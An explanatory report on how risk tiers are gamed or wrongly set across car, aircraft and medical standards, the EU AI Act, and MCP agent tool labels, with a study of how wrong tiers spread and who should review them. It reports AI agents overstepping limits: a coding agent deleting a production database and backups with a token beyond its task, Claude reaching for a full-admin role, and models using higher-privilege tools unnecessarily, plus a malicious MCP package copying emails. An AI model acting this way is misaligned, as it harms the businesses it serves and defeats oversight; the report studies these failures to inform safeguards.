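Some false labels on agent tools are honest mistakes, and others depend on which definition of "destructive" the author followed. An author may also choose a label to save trouble, regardless of what the tool does.

Gaming a risk level means changing the label, or the facts people use to choose it, without changing the hazard. For example, the shop might rename its refund tool "customer credit adjustments" and rate it low because that sounds harmless, even though a fraudster can still take as much as before. A lower tier is reasonable if a redesign reduces the hazard first, such as when the shop's payment company agrees to cap refunds at $50, so each call can lose less money.

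Gaming also requires intent, which is much harder to establish than a wrong label. An engineer who wants a lower level and one who believes it is correct may write the same analysis. In most published cases, the evidence shows that a low rating benefited the company, but not whether anyone chose it for that reason.

### What a lower level saves

Khastgir and colleagues write that the car industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" to keep development costs down, and that this bias can make ratings inconsistent. A lower rating can reduce the cost of software testing. At ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 highly recommends running the design model and the finished code on the same inputs and comparing the results, which adds considerable cost, but at A and B it only recommends this. Khastgir and colleagues describe the bias but didn't measure it, so its size is unknown.

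Understating a product's risk tends to bring lighter requirements only when it moves the product to a lower level. A medical app that moves from class IIa to class I no longer needs an outside assessor, and a tool that moves from "write" to "read-only" may lose its approval prompt. Gaming is therefore most likely among products close to a threshold, where a slight understatement is enough to change the level.

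### Narrowing the stated purpose

When a product's risk level depends on its intended use, its maker can lower the level by describing a narrower use. WHOOP's disclaimers about diagnosis are an example, though not evidence of bad faith, since the company argued its case openly.

The same tactic can be used under the EU's AI Act. The Act places heavy duties on high-risk AI systems, including those intended for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Whether a system has a listed use depends largely on the purpose stated by its provider, the company that supplies it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would limit a provider's ability to avoid the high-risk category through wording. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks documents, and its terms of service forbid use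 in hiring, but its website shows the agent ranking job applicants. Under the draft, the website would outweigh the terms of service and the agent would be high-risk. A general-purpose product would also be high-risk if its materials didn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

For AI built into physical products, the risk level depends on the consequences of a failure as well as the purpose. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) describes one of the Commission's examples, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it may still count as a safety component because a failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* concludes that calling such software a "performance optimiser" won't keep it out of the high-risk class. The failure test works because it doesn't depend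 on how the provider describes the software. Wording matters more for the uses in Annex III, where classification still starts from the stated purpose.

### Splitting to stay under a threshold

A documented case of splitting comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, withdrew $50,000 at a time until bank staff asked about the withdrawals, then switched to amounts under $10,000. He pleaded guilty in 2015. The timing of the switch was strong evidence of intent, which a series of small withdrawals alone would not have been.

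A developer can split a function in a similar way. A hiring system might use three linked agents, one to extract applicants' qualifications, one to score them and one to sort the scores. The first and third look like clerical software, but together the three rank applicants. Under the Commission's draft, a combined system counts as one system, including when it consists of agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, this is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules through strategic design. Freshfields notes a limited exception for parts that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

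Splitting can also be legitimate. Anthropic's ban on tools that mix reading and writing forces tool authors to split them, which makes the hazard easier to see because each part gets its own label. ASIL decomposition lowers the level of individual parts but keeps the original requirement for the whole. Splitting can hide risk when nobody still rates the whole.

### Taking credit for a person

A risk rating can also fall because assessors assume someone will step in. Boeing's rating of MCAS relied on pilots reacting within four seconds. That assumption was convenient for Boeing, but it came from FAA guidance, so it doesn't prove that Boeing was gaming the rating.

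The Commission's draft largely rules out this kind of credit. Human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of Annex III, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Act requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk, so a provider can't use that oversight to argue that a system isn't high-risk. COCIR's proposal for medical software would instead lower the class by up to two levels if a health professional reviews the output.

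A drawback of the Commission's approach is that a system gets the same class whether an expert carefully checks every output or an employee approves them all without reading. But any provider can claim that a person checks the output, and a regulator would struggle to verify how well. Freshfields points out that human involvement may still help a provider argue that its system does only preparatory work, which matters under Article 6(3).

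### Presenting a new function as a minor change

Boeing decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. This is the best-documented case of this method, because the minutes show that employees were thinking about certification and training costs. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding what training pilots needed.

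The AI Act gives providers a new reason to call changes minor. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, sets December 2, 2027 as the start date for the high-risk rules on Annex III uses. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could avoid the rules for as long as none of its updates counted as significant, so it would have a reason to argue that replacing the underlying language model was a minor change.

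### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its own system is not high-risk even if it has a listed use. The exception exists because the listed areas include much routine software. For example, a program that finds duplicate job applications is part of hiring but has little influence on who gets the job.

The general test is whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. The examples mostly follow Freshfields' account of the Commission's draft.

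| Condition | What could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting documents into fixed categories | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
| It improves work that a person has already completed | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Producing a materially different result |
| It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them | Finding hiring decisions that break with earlier practice | Replacing or influencing a past decision without proper human review |
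| It prepares for an assessment | Indexing and searching files | Recommending a decision in a particular case |

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. For example, software that looks for unusual hiring decisions might qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) interprets the draft's four conditions as exhaustive and narrow, so a provider can't qualify for the exception just by arguing that its system is harmless. This makes the exception harder to apply too broadly, but a harmless system that meets none of the conditions stays high-risk. The conditions still leave room for judgement. For example, software that flags a contradiction may lead a person to change the result, and the provider has to decide whether that still counts as improving finished work.

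A provider that uses the exception doesn't need anyone's approval in advance, but it must document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. It must also register the system in an EU database and give national authorities the assessment if they ask.

A national market surveillance authority can overrule the provider's classification under Article 80 of the Act. It must evaluate the classification if it has sufficient reason to believe that the system is high-risk. If the provider was wrong, the authority orders it to bring the system into compliance. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Article 99 caps fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies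 the lower figure applies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to slightly larger firms. The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, which could include some agents from the large AI companies.

An authority can correct a classification without proving intent, but it must prove intent to punish the misclassification itself. This protects a provider that made an honest mistake, though a provider that gamed the exception and left no record of its motive may only have to comply late.

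### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for systems that use the exception. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council restored it, and Paul, Weiss says they did so after pushback from the EU's two data protection bodies. The final text, published on July 24, 2026, keeps the duty but shortens the form.

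The case for keeping registration is stronger than the case for abolishing it. Without registration, authorities would struggle to find out who had used the exception, and they can't request an assessment of a system they don't know exists. In the final text, the lawmakers call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The argument for abolishing it is that a system that poses no significant risk shouldn't require paperwork designed for systems that do, but filling in a form takes little work compared with the duties that the provider avoids.

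The Digital Omnibus deleted two items from the form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. The entry still gives the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A rejected job applicant could learn that the provider says an employer's software does only "preparatory" work, but not why. Deleting the summary saves providers very little, since they have to write down their reasons anyway.

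Some critics blame the high-risk rules themselves. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If the Act puts too many systems in the high-risk class, a provider that dishonestly stretches a condition may still end up at the right level. That would be a reason to correct the list of uses rather than tolerate the stretching, because providers of dangerous systems can stretch the same conditions. There is no enforcement record to settle this, as the rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027.

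### Read-only labels on agent tools

A tool interrupts people less in Claude and ChatGPT if its author sets `readOnlyHint` to true. The author therefore benefits from the lower risk level and is also the first to decide it, as providers are under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. Unlike the Act, MCP requires no written assessment or registration, and no authority can fine the author for a false label. OpenAI comes closer to the Act's requirements by asking for a written justification of certain labels in its directory.

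*Don't believe everything you read* describes a real server that resembles the shop's lookup tool. The documentation for `zerops-mcp` presented it as a read-only connection to GitHub, but the server also contained an undocumented function that changes user information. Another server, `longport-mcp`, offered access to a financial trading service, but its documentation omitted the functions that submit and cancel orders. The study compared documentation with code, so it doesn't show whether either server also had false annotations.

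It also doesn't show why the documentation was wrong. Mismatches can arise without malice, for example when a developer adds a function and forgets to update the description. Severe mismatches were rare among the most popular servers, which would fit carelessness in small projects at least as well as deliberate deception.

Attackers have an obvious motive to mislabel tools, but honest authors may be tempted too. In one of the study's examples, a tool looks up a user's profile and records the time of the lookup. It isn't read-only by MCP's strict definition, because it updates data. Many authors would label it read-only anyway, reasoning that a timestamp harms nobody and that a prompt before every lookup would annoy users. The timestamp may well be harmless, but the client can't distinguish this label from the one on the shop's lookup tool, which overwrites an email address.

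Deployers can game their own tiers as well. If approvals pile up, the shop might raise its limit for unattended refunds from $50 to $100. That is legitimate if the owner decides faster service is worth the extra risk, but it becomes gaming if the shop records $80 refunds as low-risk just to clear the queue.

### Claiming too high a level

Sellers can also benefit from a high level. A chip maker can advertise a processor as "ASIL D" because buyers associate the strictest level with safety. The advertisement can be accurate and still mislead, because the label covers only the requirements the chip maker assumed. A tool vendor could similarly advertise a payment tool as "suitable for high-risk use" without stating which safeguards it expects the deployer to provide.

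Over-classification can also shift blame. California requires businesses to warn people about exposure to certain chemicals, and many post warnings without measuring the exposure because a missing warning can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary one costs little. A tool author has a similar reason to mark every tool destructive. The client then requests the user's approval before each call, which takes the user's time and attention. If something goes wrong, the author can point out that the user approved the call.

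A cautious label isn't by itself evidence of blame-shifting, since MCP treats unlabelled tools as dangerous by default. Labelling a tool destructive looks more suspicious if the author knows it only reads public data.

### Signs a reviewer can look for

A reviewer rarely has proof of intent, but some patterns justify a closer look. All of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
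|---|---|---|
| Many scores or amounts fall just below a threshold | Designers aimed for the limit, or the amounts match common prices | Whether the pattern began when the threshold did |
| A rating falls although the design hasn't changed | New test results, or a corrected mistake | The dated reason for the change |
| The stated purpose is narrower than the advertising or the inputs suggest | Different people wrote the two, or an input is left over from an old version | What the product does in a test |
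| The rating depends on a person stepping in | Nobody could test this before the product existed | How often people stepped in during trials |
| A new function shares an old one's name and paperwork | It really is a small extension | Whether its limits, inputs or permissions have changed |
| All of an author's tools have the same label | The tools do similar things, or the author used a template | The tools whose names or inputs fit the label least |

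Bunching just below a threshold is easy to mistake for gaming. In 2013 the US tax agency seized more than $35,000 from a family grocery in Michigan that regularly deposited just under $10,000 in cash. The owners explained that their insurance covered only $10,000 in cash, so they made deposits before the store held more than that. The agency eventually returned the money.

The shop could use its order records to investigate a similar pattern. Suppose it starts requiring approval for refunds above $50, and the number of refunds between $40 and $50 rises from 20 a month to 44. Customers who would have received slightly more than $50 may have accepted $49 to avoid waiting, which would account for the 24 extra refunds. Those refunds are smaller, so nobody has gamed the limit. Alternatively, employees may have split each of 12 $90 refunds into two payments of $45. The shop would then find two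 refunds on each of 12 orders, and it would be paying out as much as before without anyone's approval.

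## How does a wrong tier spread through an agent system?

The wrong read-only label on the shop's lookup tool has the same effects whether its author was careless or dishonest. People and programs rely on the label, and some of their decisions remove the checks that could have revealed the error.

### From the author's label to another agent

Suppose the author submits the lookup tool to a directory, where the shop finds it.

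1. The author sets `readOnlyHint` to true. Comparing a customer's record before and after a lookup would reveal the mistake, but MCP doesn't require any such test.
2. The directory lists the tool with its label. A functional test would reveal the overwritten address only if the tester looked at the customer's record afterwards. A tester who checked only that the right order came back would pass the tool.
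3. The client skips the approval prompt. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust. A prompt could have shown an employee that a request to look up a parcel contained a new email address.
4. The shop lets read-only tools run unattended. It also gives the lookup tool the same database account as its other tools, since a tool that only reads seems unlikely to misuse it. An account without permission to write would have exposed the error, because the first attempt to overwrite an address would have failed.
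5. The client logs each call as a lookup, and an employee reads a random one in 20. If an attacker changes three addresses, the chance that the employee reads any of those calls is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The employee must then notice that the address is new.
6. Another developer builds a customer-summary tool that calls the lookup tool, and labels it read-only because everything inside it has that label. A marketing agent starts using the summary tool. The agent's owner sees only the summary tool's definition, which doesn't mention the lookup tool.

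By the last step, a directory, a client, a shop and a second developer all appear to support the label, but none of them has added any evidence for the author's claim. The shop would probably learn of the error from a customer who had stopped receiving emails.

Many deployers would have no log to sample at step 5. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing the agents' actions.

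Handing work to a second agent can also make a request look better authorised than it is. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code starts a subagent, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task at the handover and reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back. If this review finds a problem, Claude receives a warning with the results, but the subagent has already acted.

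Once someone finds a wrong tier, the organization has to work out which agents relied on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose keeping a map of which agents depend on which others. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it, directly or through other agents, and left the other ten running. The simulation's blocking rule guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence about real systems. The map also helps only after someone has noticed a failure.

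### Four routes

Errors can spread by four routes, which need different corrections.

| Route | How the error spreads | Example | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | A later decision adopts an earlier one | The client skips prompts because of the author's label | A corrected label, if the client reads it again |
| Copying | An author reuses code or labels from another tool | The author turns the lookup tool into a returns-lookup tool | A separate correction to each copy |
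| Composition | Someone rates a larger tool from the labels of its parts | The customer-summary tool | A new rating for the larger tool |
| Staleness | A tool changes but its label doesn't | An update makes a harmless lookup tool overwrite addresses | A new check after each change |

Composition can also create a risk that none of the parts has, as when an agent can both read private data and email strangers.

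Shi and colleagues found possible signs of copying within servers. On servers with more than one mismatch between description and code, 66% of the mismatches were of the server's most common type. The researchers suggest that shared templates and habits may explain this. Some of this clustering would appear even without copying, though, because on a server with two mismatches the most common type always accounts for at least half.

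### How safety standards pass levels to parts

Under the medical, aircraft and car standards, when software parts run together, each part by default takes the highest level of anything it could affect.

| Standard | Default | What justifies a lower level for one part |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Each part inherits the class of the whole | A written explanation of how the design segregates the part from the rest |
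| DO-178C | All parts take the level of the worst failure that any of them could contribute to | Partitioning that stops one part from corrupting another's code or data, or using up its processor time |
| ISO 26262 | Parts that run together all take the highest level among them | Evidence that a failure in the lower-level part can't cascade into a higher-level one |

In the hospital pump, a program that only displays the battery charge would start in class C along with the software that controls the dose. The manufacturer could lower the display program's class by running it on a separate processor that shares nothing with the dose software's processor, which is the example IEC 62304 gives. Under DO-178C, software that keeps other parts separate must meet the highest level among those parts, because its failure would expose all of them.

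Under these standards, anyone who wants a lower level has to justify it. Once an author has filled in an agent tool's labels, this burden is reversed. The lookup tool starts with a low tier, and someone at the shop has to find a reason to raise it.

Mistakes can still spread when parts inherit their level from above. If engineers rate a hazard too low, or don't redo the rating after a redesign, as with MCAS, every part that serves the function gets too low a level.

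### What separates tools that share an agent?

Running each tool on its own server keeps the tools out of each other's memory, but information can still pass between them through the model. The model reads what one tool returns and writes the inputs for the next, so text from the lookup tool can end up in an email or a refund request. ISO 26262 lists the exchange of information, alongside memory and timing, as one way software parts can interfere with each other.

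The shop's tools also affect each other without going through the model. The lookup tool changes the address on a customer's record, and the email tool later sends a message to that address. Under the aircraft rule, the lookup tool should have at least the email tool's tier unless the shop can show that the two tools are separate.

Several measures would provide some real separation:

- The lookup tool could use a database account that can only read. This makes the label true in practice for the shop's own records, whatever the author wrote.
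- The email tool could accept a customer number instead of an address, and take the address from a record that no agent tool can change.
- A separate agent could handle customers' messages and pass on only an order number and one of a few fixed request types. Those fields leave no room for a planted instruction.

Instructing the model to keep the tools apart would not count as separation, because the model is the component the tools share. By the reasoning in DO-178C, the shop should check its database permissions as carefully as it checks the refund tool, since other protections depend on those permissions.

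When pump software inherits a higher level, it needs more development and testing before sale. If the shop responds to a higher inherited tier by requiring approval for every lookup, an employee has to review each call. The shop could instead use the inherited tier to decide how thoroughly to test the lookup tool, and decide separately which calls need a person's approval.

### How likely is at least one wrong label?

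The chance that an agent has at least one mislabelled tool rises quickly with the number of tools. If each label has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance for n tools is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that all n labels are right is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a p of 2.5%, that is about 40% for 20 tools and about 7% for the shop's three tools. The value of p is illustrative, though it is close to the share of tools that Shi and colleagues' checker flagged mainly for undeclared side effects.

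Independence is a poor assumption because errors cluster in a few servers. Suppose every server offers 20 tools, and 5% of servers mislabel ten of them while the rest make no mistakes. The average error rate is still 2.5%, but the risk now depends on where the shop gets its tools:

| Source of the 20 tools | Chance of at least one wrong label | Average number wrong if any are |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 5% | 10 |
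| Four servers, five random tools from each | 18% | 2.7 |
| Twenty servers, one random tool from each | 40% | 1.3 |

The average number of wrong labels is 0.5 in every row. Clustering makes it less likely that the shop has any wrong labels, but if it has one, it probably has several.

Shi and colleagues' data on descriptions show a similar pattern. Their checker flagged 11.2% of tools, and servers with usable tool descriptions had about eight of them each. If errors were independent and every server were the same size, about 63% of those servers would have at least one flagged tool, but only 38% did. Part of the gap arises because some servers have many more tools than others, so carelessness can explain at most part of it.

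### When an update makes a label false

A correct label can become false when a tool's code changes. *Don’t believe everything you read* presents two versions of a profile tool with the same description. One records the time of each lookup, and the other deletes the user's record. An update from the first to the second could leave the definition that the client receives unchanged.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About 51% changed their description, packages or web address between versions. About 41% made at least one change that left every identifier the same, such as a rewritten description. 370 servers, or 4%, moved to a different host but kept their registered name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

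These figures don't show how many labels became false. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan could compare only what servers advertise. A rewritten description may also just correct a typo. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, perhaps because authors often fix mistakes soon after a release. A directory that reviewed a server on its first day could therefore be relying on a check of an outdated version.

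Two other studies looked at the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of servers' original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers and found that seven tools had begun to respond differently. Every server still reported the same version number, so checking it would not have revealed the changes. Some of the changes may be harmless, since one of the seven was a recommendation tool for AWS, which could return new suggestions without any change to its code.

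Kraishan recommends that clients record a server's host and a digital fingerprint of its package at first use, and alert the user if either changes. This would catch new code in a tool that the shop had downloaded, but not new code behind the same web address. The shop also can't safely limit its checks to tools that change often. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked an MCP registry for 89 days, found that using servers' past changes to decide which ones to recheck missed some of the descriptions that needed rechecking. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact content that someone reviewed, and periodically checking everything.

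### Incidents

Documented incidents fit these routes only partly. In September 2025, an MCP package called `postmark-mcp` secretly copied users' emails to an attacker. Postmark, the email service it impersonated, says the attacker built trust over 15 versions and added the copying in version 1.0.16. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, found that the attacker had taken Postmark's legitimate code and added a single line. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to September 15 and the altered version to September 17, which would leave only two days for the attacker to build trust.

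The case combines copying with a harmful update, but it doesn't clearly involve a wrong tier. An email tool already affects people outside the agent, so even with a correct label, the system would at most have asked the user for approval. The user would have seen the intended recipient and message and approved them without knowing about the hidden copy.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned only a staging environment used for testing. Railway (2026), which hosted the database, says the agent used a long-lived access token it found on a developer's machine. The token covered the whole account, but PocketOS says it had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know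 it could delete data.

The error here was in a permission, not a tool's label, but the consequences were similar. PocketOS had judged the token by its purpose, much as the shop judges the lookup tool by its label. The risk of deletion also depended on how someone requested it. Railway's dashboard kept deleted storage volumes for 48 hours, while its API erased them immediately. Anyone who rated deletion from experience with the dashboard would have rated deletion through the API too low. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours in both cases, which limits the damage even if another customer's token is too broad.

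Anthropic describes a related case that its classifier caught. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

It is risky to give an agent a powerful tool and assume it will use the tool only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, all capable of doing the job. Six models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, but mostly after other tools had failed. It started with a higher-privilege tool in five tasks, and in 35 it tried two lower-privilege tools before switching to a higher-privilege one. The failures were temporary faults, such as connection errors, and did not indicate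 that the task needed higher privileges. Newer models may do better.

### When too many prompts cause errors

Over-classifying one tool causes approval fatigue, which makes people review other tools' prompts less carefully. If the shop's employees behaved like the testers in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, 50 unnecessary lookup prompts would cut their chance of catching a fraudulent refund from about one in six to one in twenty.

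That comparison probably isn't exact. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following anyone over time. Testers who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may be overrepresented in the later group. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects.

Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for Claude Code, up from 93% in its first account of auto mode. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have made fewer bad requests.

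Wu and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how often developers approve an agent's actions without close review. Of those surveyed, 64% said they often did so for at least one of seven types of action. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, the category that includes most MCP tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely as the rest to say they often approved some actions without close review (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

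Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative and the developers were describing their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall result, which gives no sign that warnings make people more careful.

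Other studies suggest repetition plays a part. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They reviewed finished code, not permission prompts, and better code from the agents could explain some of the change.

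Tired users may also switch the prompts off, which turns over-classification into under-classification. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the action had automatic approval. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

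In 31 of the 105 cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't show what the script does. Prompts for the lookup tool could have the same weakness. An employee who saw only "Look up order 1182" would have no reason to refuse, but probably would have one if the prompt said "Change this customer's email address".

Reducing prompts helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, assuming that each prompt makes users more likely to approve the next one. When prompts covered only amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and about four-fifths of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. These percentages depend on how quickly the simulated users are assumed to tire. But the shop would face the same problem if it reduced its prompts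 by exempting every tool labelled read-only.

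## Who should check the tier, and how independent must they be?

A shop that skips the approval prompt for every read-only tool relies on those labels being right. Suppose an auditor confirms that an employee approved every email and refund and that only read-only tools ran without approval. The lookup tool would pass this audit even if its tier were wrong, because the auditor checked only whether the shop followed its tiers.

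Checking the work done under a tier and checking the tier itself are separate reviews that need different evidence. A reviewer can check the work by reading the approval log. To check the tier, the reviewer has to find out what the tool does and how much harm that could cause in this shop.

A reviewer of the work can reasonably concentrate on high-tier tools, where a missed approval does the most harm. That approach fails for checking the tiers themselves, because a company that reviews only its high tiers will never find an under-classified tool. An over-classified tool at least gets attention, so someone may notice that it is harmless. European medical software has the same gap, since no notified body reviews a product wrongly declared class I.

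### How carmakers review the rating itself

ISO 26262 grades the independence of reviewers on a four-step scale:

| Level | Is the review required? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but the standard recommends it | Someone other than the author |
| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the author |
| I2 | Yes | Someone from another team, who doesn't report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product |

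Another person may notice a slip that the author keeps missing. Someone from another team also doesn't answer to the manager who set the author's deadline. At I3, the reviewer's budget doesn't depend on the department that wants to finish the product.

The standard applies this scale differently to the rating and to the work that follows from it. The second column below covers the review of the hazard analysis that produces the rating. The third covers the functional safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether the finished system is safe enough.

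| Highest level among the safety goals | Reviewing the hazard analysis | Assessing the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | I3 | No requirement |
| ASIL B | I3 | I0 |
| ASIL C | I3 | I2 |
| ASIL D | I3 | I3 |

A carmaker may leave out the assessment at ASIL B, and the standard makes no recommendation about it at ASIL A, but the review of the hazard analysis still takes place (ISO, 2012). That review also covers hazards rated QM, so a team that rates everything QM, and so avoids the standard's other safety requirements, still needs someone from outside its department to agree.

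A reviewer from another department of the same carmaker qualifies under I3, so the scale protects better against pressure from a project than against company-wide pressure to save money.

### What independence means for aircraft software

DO-178C requires less separation. According to *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from the software-testing tool vendor LDRA, the checker must be someone other than the developer, or a tool that does an equivalent job. The checker can work for the same company as the developer and have the same boss. The aim is to stop one misreading of a requirement from shaping both the code and its test. Quality assurance staff, who check that the team followed its own plans, also need the authority to make developers correct the problems they find.

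The number of objectives that require independence depends on the level:

| What someone independent must check | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Source code and configuration data | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the running program meets its detailed requirements | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test procedures, results and coverage | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
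| Quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 |

If engineers rate level A software as level C, the project loses all 25 independent checks of the requirements, design, code and tests. None of the standard's 71 objectives would reveal the mistake, because the software team works to whatever level it is given.

LDRA also describes a problem with generating code from a formal model of the design and then verifying it with the same modelling software. The code and the model may agree while both are wrong about the real aircraft, so LDRA recommends going back to the requirements. A similar problem could arise if one language model wrote a tool, chose its labels and then checked them for a directory. For the lookup tool, going back to the requirements would mean asking what should happen to a customer's record, then looking at the record.

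### How Congress changed FAA delegation

Boeing's authorised representatives were often different people from the engineers whose work they approved, but Boeing employed them all. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept this arrangement but tried to make the representatives more independent. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the law also authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's own technical staff.

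Starting January 1, 2022, the law required the FAA to approve each person whom a manufacturer selects as a representative (U.S. Code, *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*). The law also made it illegal to interfere with representatives' work. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* gives undue pressure and unrelated assignments as examples. The ban covers supervisors at companies that make airliners, who can face civil penalties (U.S. Code, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*).

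Two other sections of the U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* deal more directly with wrong ratings. Section 105 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and about later changes to those systems. Under that rule, Boeing would have had to report the 2016 redesign of MCAS. Under Section 106, if a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of the feature, except for routine tasks.

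Boeing rated MCAS hazardous in one situation, so section 106 would probably have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. But the FAA still learns about most features from the manufacturer. If a company rated every failure of a new function as major or lower, the agency might not realise that the limit applied. The duty to disclose is better protection against this, because it depends on what the system does, not on how the company rates it.

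The law also ordered an outside review of how well delegation was working. In February 2024 the expert panel reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, leaving less room for interference, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking of employees for layoffs. A representative could have FAA approval and legal protection but still depend on Boeing for a pay rise. ISO's I3 is meant to remove that kind of dependence, at least on the department whose work is under review.

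In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly, which is separate from approving a design or its hazard ratings.

### Expertise, cost and delay

More independence doesn't always produce a better review. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that carmakers can easily find truly independent reviewers, because a company may have few experts in a subject and assign them to several projects. A reviewer who doesn't know the design may fail to see what is missing from the documents, especially since the developers will usually present strong evidence for their own conclusion. Van Eikema Hommes suggests that having the engineering team follow good practice at every stage may work better.

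A reviewer needs both the information to judge a tier and the freedom to act on that judgment. MCAS is evidence against relying on the team alone, since Boeing's engineers raised the right doubts and the company still didn't act. The FAA's engineers were more independent but knew too little to object.

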